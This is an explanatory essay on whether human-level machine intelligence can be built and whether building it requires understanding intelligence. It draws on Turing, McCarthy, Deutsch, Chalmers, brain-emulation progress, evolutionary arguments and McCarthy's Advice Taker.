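# Whether human-level machine intelligence can be built, and whether building it requires understanding intelligence

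## The two claims and what they mean

A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can, about as well as they can. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Two claims about it have been linked since the 1950s. The possibility claim is that people can build such a machine. The understanding claim is that they must first understand how intelligence works, perhaps by writing reasoning down in a language exact enough for a machine to follow.

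Neither claim follows from the other. If engineers built a human-level machine that nobody could explain, that would settle the possibility claim and count heavily against the understanding claim. Decades of failure are harder to interpret, because we would expect them equally if such a machine is impossible or if it is possible but the theory is missing.

"Intelligence" also needs a definition. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes muscle, eyesight and money, which also help people reach their goals. McCarthy admitted that nobody yet had a solid definition that didn't refer to human beings, because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation count as intelligent. His definition also leaves out consciousness. Philosophers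 often distinguish "strong" AI, which would have genuine thoughts and feelings, from "weak" AI, which would only appear to have a mind, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. The possibility claim concerns what a machine can do, so a machine with no inner experience could still make it true.

### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

On 20 February 1947, the mathematician Alan Turing gave the London Mathematical Society his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, about an electronic computer he had designed. He asked how far a computing machine could in principle simulate human activities. Until then, he said, people had given such machines only jobs they had thought out in detail, so the user always understood in principle what was going on. Turing saw no need for this restriction, and imagined a machine that rewrote its own instructions beyond recognition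 but still did worthwhile calculations. He wanted "a machine that can learn from experience". McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* later described the lecture as apparently the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence.

Three years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a human being in written conversation. He asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of the day would, and that is the possibility claim. He also wished to allow for engineers who build a machine that works but cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was largely experimental. So by 1950 Turing had accepted the possibility claim without accepting that building such a machine requires understanding intelligence.

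McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) combined the two claims in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name. They proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer studying artificial intelligence, working from the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine ...". This conjecture makes the possibility claim that a machine can simulate intelligence, but bases it on a precise description of intelligence, which is a kind of understanding.

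Read strictly, the conjecture is that describing intelligence is enough to simulate it, which leaves open whether another route would also work. But people who start from it will naturally look for descriptions first, and the proposers saw the field's difficulties in those terms. They wrote that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small, but that the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of them. They also planned to study networks of artificial neurons, and thought that this problem, too, needed more theoretical work.

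### Who holds which combination

McCarthy still held both claims in 2007. He wrote that a program's abilities correspond to the mechanisms its designers understand well enough to put into it. In his view, when a computer does worse than a person at some task, or needs an enormous amount of computation to do as well, its designers have not understood what the task requires. He thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, but nobody knew how to program them. The physicist David Deutsch defended both claims on different grounds in a 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School. He argued that the laws of physics guarantee that AGI is possible, and that building it requires philosophical progress first.

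Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that people have already built it. They say current language models, the systems behind chatbots, count as AGI by the standard that people apply to one another. That standard is to match the breadth and depth of an individual person, which is easier than doing nearly everything people can do. Their co-author Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, suggests that this did not require understanding intelligence. In Johnson's report on their work for UC San Diego, he says that "we do not understand why we were successful".

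People who reject the possibility claim also disagree about the role of understanding. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) share something close to McCarthy's premise. They hold that a machine with human intelligence would need an adequate model of whatever produces that intelligence, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. They argue that nobody can ever have such a model, because mathematics can only partly capture a human being living among other people. The philosopher J. R. Lucas did not need this premise. His 1961 argument, quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), starts from a theorem in mathematical logic. If it succeeds, it applies to every machine of the relevant kind, however much its builders understood.

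| Can people build it? | Must they understand intelligence first? | Who holds this |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | McCarthy; Deutsch |
| Yes | No | Turing; Chen and colleagues, who think it has happened |
| No | Yes, and the understanding is out of reach | Landgrebe and Smith |
| No | It makes no difference | Lucas |

A good argument against the understanding claim would therefore take away Landgrebe and Smith's main premise and leave Lucas's argument standing.

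### Computation in plain words

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps. In school addition, for example, you start with the right-hand column, add the digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and move left. Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it with a human clerk who must follow fixed rules from a book exactly and has unlimited paper. In the machine, part of the memory holds the rules, and programming means writing them.

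A Turing machine is a stripped-down version of that clerk. It has a strip of paper, as long as the job requires, divided into squares. A device reads one square at a time, and a short table determines what it does next. For example, a table might have two entries: on a stroke, move one square right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. If the strip has three strokes in a row and the machine starts at the leftmost, it ends with four strokes on the strip, having added one to three. Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of any other once the other's table is written on its strip, so, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each job.

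The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing reached independently in the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a fixed procedure. For example, a clerk can find out whether 91 is prime by dividing it by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on, stopping at 7, which divides it evenly. If the thesis is true, some Turing machine can carry out this procedure, and the same holds for every procedure anyone will ever devise. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "following a fixed procedure" is an informal idea. On its own, it does not imply that a machine can do what a brain does, since a brain may not be following a procedure of this kind.

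A formal system consists of some starting expressions and exact rules for making new ones. For example, a tiny system might start with X and let you add XX to the end at any point. It yields XXX and XXXXX, but never XXXX. A program can check every step without any information about what X stands for. A person looking at the system from outside can also see that every expression it yields has an odd number of X's. Lucas's argument depends on a far deeper contrast of this kind, between what a system can prove and what a mathematician can see to be true about it.

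### Learning in plain words

A neural network is a large collection of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. For example, one unit's signal might mean "take an umbrella". One input is 1 if the morning sky is dark, the other is 1 if rain is forecast, and each is otherwise 0. The weights are 0.4 and 0.5, and the unit signals when the total is above 0.7, so it signals only when the sky is dark and rain is forecast.

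Training adjusts the weights automatically. Suppose the records contain several wet days that began with a clear sky and a forecast of rain. The unit gets all of them wrong, because 0.5 is below 0.7. A training program raises the second weight until it reaches, say, 0.8, and the errors disappear. In the usual version, what the program tries to make small is the average error over *n* examples, which Landgrebe and Smith write as

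$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the network's output for example *i*, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart the two are. In the umbrella case, the rule that forecasts matter more than clouds came from adjusting the weights to fit the records, and nobody wrote it. Anyone can find that rule by looking at the two weights, but this is impossible when there are billions of them.

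A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given "The opposite of hot is", it assigns a high probability to "cold". Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

### Four senses of "impossible"

Some people who call human-level machine intelligence impossible mean that the idea is contradictory, like the idea of a largest whole number. No experiment could support or refute this kind of claim. Turing answered a version of it in 1947, and McCarthy reports that the philosopher John Searle considers the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent. Lucas's argument is also of this kind, since it relies on logic and mathematics.

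Something can be free of contradiction and still violate the laws of physics, as a perpetual motion machine does. Deutsch argues that human-level machine intelligence is possible under those laws. In his view, some program can imitate, to any desired precision, everything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. Brains are physical objects, so a program can do what they do. Deutsch's principle is much stronger than the Church-Turing thesis, because it covers physical systems and not only procedures that a clerk could follow. Landgrebe and Smith reply that it is an unproved conjecture about physics.

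A machine is possible in principle if logic, mathematics and physics don't rule it out, whatever resources it would take. It may still be impractical to build. Deutsch adds the condition that the program must have enough time and memory, and a problem is intractable when the amount needed grows too fast with the problem's size. Suppose a lock opens for only one setting of a row of switches, and there is no clue to which. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, which a patient person could try. Three hundred switches have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable in this technical sense, and offer a proof. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning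 is Intractable*, disputes that the proof shows this.

The weakest sense is that nobody can do it with present methods. One new idea can make a claim like this false. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. He also noted that various people had concluded from the lack of success so far that it must be impossible, which is a much stronger claim. Deutsch judged in 2012 that the field had made no progress whatever in six decades, but he still held that AGI must be possible.

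Landgrebe and Smith are hard to classify because they call AGI mathematically impossible, yet they are materialists about the mind and do not claim that its workings would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to compute them. This is closest to the weakest sense, but without a date, since they hold that no future method will overcome this limit on what people can know.

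### Three senses of "understanding how intelligence works"

The most ambitious kind of understanding is a general theory of what intelligence is and what any system must have to possess it. Deutsch asks for this. He thinks nobody can begin to guess what an AGI program must do without a correct philosophy of how people create new explanations, and he finds that philosophy in Karl Popper. McCarthy, whose demand is a little different, described two routes to human-level AI. One is to understand the human intellect well enough to simulate it, and the other is to understand the problems the world presents to anyone trying to achieve goals in it. He took the second, but expected both to succeed eventually.

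Knowing the mechanisms inside a finished machine is a separate kind of understanding. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei describes how researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he leads, asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced how internal activity representing "Dallas" triggered activity representing "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin". They had also found more than 30 million such internal concepts in one mid-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that the people building the leading models still admit they do not fully understand them.

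Another kind of knowledge is knowing a procedure that produces an intelligent machine. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. The developers of a language model likewise choose the network's general layout, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from these. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) recommends working this way on purpose. He argues that researchers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover things, because the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand.

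Someone who writes a program line by line has both of the last two kinds of knowledge. They know how to produce the program and, more or less, what is inside it. McCarthy had such programs in mind when he tied a program's abilities to its designers' understanding, so the two claims understandably looked like one in 1955. Training a model doesn't give engineers the same knowledge of what is inside. They know how language models work in the sense that they know how to make them and what arithmetic the machine performs, but they cannot explain why a model gave one answer rather than another.

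So the strength of the understanding claim depends heavily on what counts as understanding. If understanding means only having a procedure, hardly anyone would deny the claim, since even Turing's experimenting engineers must use some procedure to build their machine. If it means having a general theory, or grasping the mechanisms before the machine exists, the claim is bold, and a single working machine whose makers lacked that knowledge would refute it.

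## The case from brains and evolution that it is possible

Humans are evidence that matter can be intelligent. Three arguments that human-level machine intelligence is possible build on this fact without relying on any particular AI method. They start from the physics of the brain, the prospect of copying a brain into a computer, and the evolution of brains.

### The argument from physics

1. The human brain is a physical system.
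2. A universal computer can simulate any physical system as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
3. A computer that simulates a brain closely enough can do the cognitive tasks that the brain does.
4. Therefore human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle.

Most of the controversy is about whether a computer can simulate any physical system. Philosophers call the claim that it can the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, after Deutsch (1985), *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. In Deutsch's version, a universal machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". Such systems include any object on which someone could experiment. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, following a rule that someone can write down in full. A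 simulation is perfect if no one could statistically distinguish it from the original by any series of measurements on its outputs.

A Turing machine fails this strict standard in classical physics. A marble can lie at any point on a continuous line, and there are more such points than finite inputs to a Turing machine, so the machine can only approximate the marble's position. Deutsch therefore described a quantum computer that, he argued, could perfectly simulate every real finite system, as far as anyone knows, although it computes no function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. For brains, the strict standard hardly matters. Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, describes a weaker one that requires only an approximation as close as anyone wants. People can still think with a mild fever or after drinking coffee, so a simulation with errors smaller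 than those disturbances would presumably be good enough.

Deutsch regarded his principle as a claim about nature, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because nobody can try all the infinitely many programs that might simulate a given object. But physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He also accepted that logic alone doesn't rule out physical objects that no algorithm can simulate. In his view, even pocket calculators are possible only because the laws of physics happen to allow them.

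Nobody had derived the principle from those laws when Nielsen wrote, partly because nobody knows how to combine quantum mechanics with gravity. The physicist John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how quantum computers could efficiently simulate some simplified theories related to the Standard Model, the best theory of particles. It was less clear whether they could do the same for general relativity, because of its singularities. These gaps concern objects like evaporating black holes, and a further argument is needed to show that they matter in the brain. Roger Penrose has offered one that relies on Gödel's theorem.

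Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle behind the physical argument is a conjecture. They are right, so the argument isn't a proof. They add that modern physics has good models of little besides artificial or highly idealised settings. But anyone who rejects the argument's conclusion on this ground should be able to suggest something that happens in a brain that no computer could even approximate. Landgrebe and Smith don't suggest anything like this, and they don't claim that the brain's workings are uncomputable.

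Their second objection is that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions. To simulate a brain from basic physics, someone would have to specify the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with the brain. This is a strong objection to that kind of simulation, but nobody is proposing to build one. The objection concerns what people can measure, so it doesn't show that human-level machine intelligence is impossible in principle. Intelligence also doesn't seem to depend on the exact state of every particle. The particles in your brain have changed state in the last minute without making you less intelligent, and identical twins can both learn algebra even though nearly every particle in their brains is in a different state. An exact starting state would matter for predicting what a particular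 person will say, but a machine could be as capable as a person without being a copy of anyone.

Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single course of events, and would not be a model that predicts an open, changing environment. But each person also lives through only one course of events and is often wrong about what happens next, so a machine with the same limitation could still be at human level.

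A machine may not need to copy a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people built heavier-than-air craft. Aircraft do not flap their wings, and people built them without knowing the starting conditions of any bird. On this reading, the brain shows only that a physical system can be intelligent, and the difficulty of measuring it is irrelevant. Landgrebe and Smith's main argument, that even such a machine would need an adequate model of human intelligence, needs separate treatment.

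Some critics accept that the mind is physical but deny that it is computational. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that a computation is a description that an observer applies to a physical process, much as a map describes a landscape. They say consciousness depends on the metabolism of a living body that has a stake in its own survival. Nasuto and colleagues once built a mobile robot controlled by living rat neurons grown in a dish, and saw no evidence that it had agency or understanding of its own.

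Most of this does not affect the possibility claim, which concerns only what a machine can do. Bishop and Nasuto's example is a "zombie mouse", which behaves exactly like a real mouse but has no inner life. But they also suggest that consciousness "could be capable of genuine causal power", an idea they trace to Penrose and others. If consciousness affects what neurons do in ways that follow no computable rule, a computer simulation of a brain would gradually diverge from the real brain, and the physical argument would fail.

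Both conditions are necessary, and there is little evidence for the second. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little reason to think that computers could not emulate whatever part consciousness plays in behaviour. He adds that if the brain does rely on a non-algorithmic process, engineers might build artificial systems that use it too. So even if this objection succeeded, it would count only against digital computers. Bishop and Nasuto themselves leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness.

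### The argument from copying a brain

Chalmers gives an argument that makes a prediction as well as a claim about what is possible:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, as the heart and every other organ seem to be. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries, and possible obstacles include a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence here is defined by behaviour, which lets him set aside the objection that an emulation might have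 no mind.

The premise that people will have this capacity is the most practical one, and the one researchers can check. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's progress since 2008 and distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to match outputs. A language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the person's style and opinions well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the same internal structure that holds it in the brain, or report that it was missing. Max Schons, who led the project, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", because they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture.

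The neuron counts below come from the researchers' own summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of single connections | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling and simple sensory responses |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Some eye movements; swimming to hold position |
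| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | Neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Activity of parts of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The fruit fly results are the most encouraging. Models of the whole adult brain, built from its wiring map, correctly predict how neurons respond and what certain circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. A fly also walks, fights, courts, learns from rejection and turns sharply in flight, and models are still far from covering that full range.

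Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first reconstruction of a worm's nervous system, which took 15 years and ended in 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron. They put recent work on zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion.

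Much of the expense of mapping a brain has been human labour. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing of each neuron, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. AI has since cut the errors in this tracing by a factor of ten or more. Scanning is also slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that 20 electron microscopes would take about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so the same microscopes would need nearly 10,000 years. More and faster microscopes could shorten this, though it would take a great many to make it practical.

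Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale brain simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory, and that memory and the links between processors are harder to provide than raw speed. The Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators have already run a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex at rest on the Fugaku supercomputer. But a large simulation can still be wrong about the brain, because its builders have to fill in everything that nobody has measured.

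Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm, even though it has only 300 neurons and its wiring has been known for four decades. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside their direct connections.

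Researchers therefore need recordings of activity as well as maps, preferably from the same animal, but such paired data are very rare. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while being able to distinguish each neuron. In mammals this may remain impossible for a long time, because recording requires a living brain, whereas mapping uses a dead one and can take as long as necessary. Researchers plan to learn from small animals how structure determines function, and then to infer the activity of larger brains from their structure.

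Building intelligence by emulating a brain would still require some understanding. A team could copy a brain without knowing how it plans or reasons, but they would have to know which biological details matter, just as a scribe copying a text in a language she can't read must know which marks are letters and which are stains. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include supporting cells, particular proteins and hundreds of signalling chemicals. Bishop and Nasuto add the brain's energy supply, since the molecule that powers neurons also carries signals between them.

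So emulation requires a good theory of neurons, but perhaps no theory of intelligence. A team that doesn't know what it can leave out has to measure everything. If it is enough to describe each neuron and its connections, the task is many orders of magnitude smaller than capturing the state of 10²⁶ particles, as Landgrebe and Smith demand. Experiments on worms and flies can help to show whether that description is enough.

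### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

The argument is that evolution has no foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Chalmers notes that a critic could object that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. He therefore suggests adding to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the step to human engineers more plausible, but defenders of the argument must then show that evolution did not depend on such luck.

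*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why it is difficult to infer from our own evolution how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose two universes have equally many planets with life, but intelligence evolves on nine out of ten of those planets in the first universe and on one in a billion in the second. Scientists in both universes could look at their own history, find that evolution produced them, and conclude that intelligence can't be very hard to evolve. They would have the same evidence and use the same reasoning, but those in the second universe would be badly wrong. Intelligence failed to evolve on almost a billion planets there for every one where it did, and those planets have no scientists to observe the failure.

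In terms of probability, let *E* be the observation that intelligence evolved on one's own planet. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid E)}{P(\text{hard}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{easy})}{P(E\mid\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}$$

Anyone able to make an observation will observe *E*, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Both probabilities in the middle fraction are therefore 1, and considering their own existence should not change how confident the scientists are that intelligence was easy to evolve. This is called an observation selection effect, because no one exists to observe the cases where intelligence failed to evolve.

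This calculation treats observers as if they were picked at random from all the observers that exist, which philosophers call the Self-Sampling Assumption. Some add the Self-Indication Assumption, that your existence is a reason to favour theories on which there are many observers like you. The first universe has 900 million times as many inhabited planets as the second, so observers who accept this second assumption should multiply the odds of easy evolution by 900 million. That would rescue the argument almost completely. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the same assumption would make you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you if you had thought it even slightly possible. They don't settle which approach is right, and spend much of their paper on evidence that counts even without the Self-Indication Assumption.

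Some of the evidence comes from other animals. The selection effect guarantees that each step toward human beings happened among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses then evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use independently of us. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also evolved these traits independently. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If getting from a primitive nervous system to this kind of intelligence required an extremely unlikely event, we would not expect to find several examples on one planet.

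This evidence has limits. Nervous systems appear to have evolved only once, so their origin could have been a fluke. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. No other living species has reached human level, although this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to get there may have prevented others from following.

The timing of evolution is another clue. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The average time needed to pick each lock ranges from a hundredth of an hour to a hundred hours. Nearly everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, because anyone who spends too long on one runs out of time. The time left over at the end is also about as long as each hard lock took, so you can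 use it to estimate how many hard locks there were.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and would probably have remained habitable for about another billion. Suppose intelligence required evolution to complete *n* very unlikely steps in sequence. Among planets that are habitable for a time *T* and complete all the steps, the fraction that finish by time *t* is about (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. With seven steps this is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or roughly one in five, so our history would not be surprising. With a hundred steps it would be less than one in a billion. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight such steps, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

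This limits the number of improbable steps, but not how improbable each one was. Among successful attempts, a lock that takes a million years to open on average looks no different from one that takes ten hours. The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He reasoned that nothing obvious connects the time evolution needs with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If evolution typically needed far less time, we would expect to have appeared earlier, so it probably needs far more and was unusually fast in our case.

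The evidence makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple brains to clever ones. It may have needed such luck earlier, to produce the first cells or the first neurons, but engineers can skip much of that history because their machines run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom judge that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still describes the argument as common and repeats their verdict. However, the argument also needs the premise that if evolution solved a problem without extraordinary luck, engineers can solve it too. Shulman and Bostrom say this premise needs separate support.

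One way to supply it is to have computers repeat what evolution did. Natural selection had no theory of intelligence, so people who reran it would not need one either. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost from the number of neurons that evolution has had to work with. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴. They multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals. To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life. With a very detailed model, which takes about 10¹⁰ operations per second for each neuron, the total is

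$$10^{25}\times10^{9}\times10^{10}=10^{44}$$

operations per second, for a whole year. With much simpler neurons their estimate falls to 10³¹, which is still a trillion times what Zanichelli and colleagues think a single human brain requires. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10¹⁶, and Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

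Engineers could improve on evolution by selecting directly for intelligence, leaving out the contest between immune systems and parasites, and setting tests that gradually become harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought such changes might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, but they had no way to tell which. To make these changes, engineers would have to know which parts of evolution were unnecessary for producing intelligence and what a good test of intelligence would be. That requires some understanding of intelligence, though much less than a full theory.

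## The view that reasoning must be formalised

McCarthy thought people would need much more understanding than that. In his programme, logical AI, a machine holds its knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and decides what to do by inferring from them that some action will achieve its goals. Someone therefore has to formalise the knowledge, which means putting it into a language with exact rules. McCarthy mainly wanted to formalise common sense, the knowledge of objects, people and actions that almost everyone has.

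In 2007 McCarthy wrote that programs had some abilities that children don't develop until their teens, but lacked others that two-year-olds have. He thought this was because programmers understood the teenagers' abilities better. A toddler's abilities may instead use far more computation than they seem to, though McCarthy thought computers had been fast enough since the 1970s.

Chess was McCarthy's main example of computation making up for a lack of understanding. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, did many millions of times as much computation as a human player. McCarthy inferred that its designers didn't understand how people play with so little, and he said much the same about Go programs. He had hoped chess would be to AI what the fruit fly was to genetics, a simple case that reveals general mechanisms. He complained that, like geneticists breeding fruit flies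 to race, researchers had concentrated on building programs that win.

But Deep Blue's victory suggests that computation can sometimes replace understanding, so McCarthy needed a reason to think that this wouldn't work for intelligence in general. His best reason was that chess has fixed rules, whereas in ordinary life nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. He liked the story of an exam question that asks how to find a building's height with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. You could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. A person can judge all these solutions, although no examiner could have listed them beforehand.

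A machine with human-level intelligence must be able to use a fact for purposes its designers never considered. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) gives the example that objects often make a noise when they collide. You can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or explain a silence. A programmer who writes a separate rule for each purpose will always leave some out. A sentence in logic states the fact once, and any program that can reason with that sentence can use it for all these purposes.

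McCarthy thought that a program that learns still needs a suitable language. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers better by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position. The program could never have discovered the opposition, a strategic principle that good players know, because no setting of those weights expresses it. McCarthy concluded that for a program to learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it".

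McCarthy refused to give a date for human-level AI because he expected it to need new ideas. In 1983 he said it would take between 5 and 500 years, and compared the field to nuclear physics. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted when nuclear energy would arrive, because physicists lacked the necessary concepts. By 1938 they had split the atom in experiments but had misinterpreted the results, so even then they couldn't tell how close they were. McCarthy (2004) gave the same range in a talk, and said that more of the same would not be enough, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, more facts of the kind already in databases, or bigger neural networks.

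### The Advice Taker

McCarthy first set out his research programme in 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes the Advice Taker, a program he planned to write with Marvin Minsky. Users would improve its behaviour by telling it facts, much as they would tell a person, and would need to know almost nothing about how it worked. McCarthy proposed that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

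His example is a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. His car is also at home. The program starts from sixteen premises, including these:

| Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|
| at(I, desk); at(desk, home); at(car, home) | The man is at his desk, and the desk and the car are at home |
| at(home, county); at(airport, county) | His home and the airport are in the same county |
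| walkable(home); drivable(county) | People can walk around the home and drive around the county |
| at(I, *a*), at(*a*, *p*), at(*b*, *p*), walkable(*p*) → can(go(*a*, *b*, walking)) | If he is at one spot in a walkable place, he can walk to any other spot in it |
| at(I, car), at(car, *a*), at(*a*, *p*), at(*b*, *p*), drivable(*p*) → can(go(*a*, *b*, driving)) | If he is at his car, he can drive it from where it is to anywhere else in the same drivable area |
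| did(go(*x*, *y*, *z*)) → at(I, *y*) | After going somewhere, he is there |
| want(at(I, airport)) | He wants to be at the airport |

The other premises include general rules about goals. One of them allows the program to join two actions into a plan if the first creates the conditions for the second. Another tells it to carry out the first action of a plan that leads to something the man wants. McCarthy's deduction has eight steps, which amount to this:

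1. The desk and the car are both at home, and the home is walkable, so from the desk the man can walk to the car.
2. The home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so from the car he can drive to the airport.
3. Walking to the car would put him at the car, and driving to the airport would put him at the airport.
4. So from his desk, walking and then driving would get him to the airport.
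5. He is at his desk and wants to be at the airport, so do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The conclusion is a command, which the program carries out. Nobody wrote a procedure for getting to the airport. If the man wanted to go to a library in the same county instead, the program would need only the library's location and the new goal.

A real machine would also store many irrelevant facts, and would have to find these sixteen premises among them. McCarthy said that any intelligence in the Advice Taker would lie in choosing the premises rather than in the deduction. He suggested filing facts under the goals they help to achieve. The program would look first for facts filed under being at the airport, then under being at a place, and then under wanting something. He left the details for another paper.

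The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel heard the paper at a conference in Teddington, England, and said it belonged in a proposed *Journal of Half-Baked Ideas*. He objected that "at" could not mean nearness, because one premise says that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C, which would make everything near everything else. McCarthy replied that he meant only the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. In any case, none of the eight steps uses this premise.

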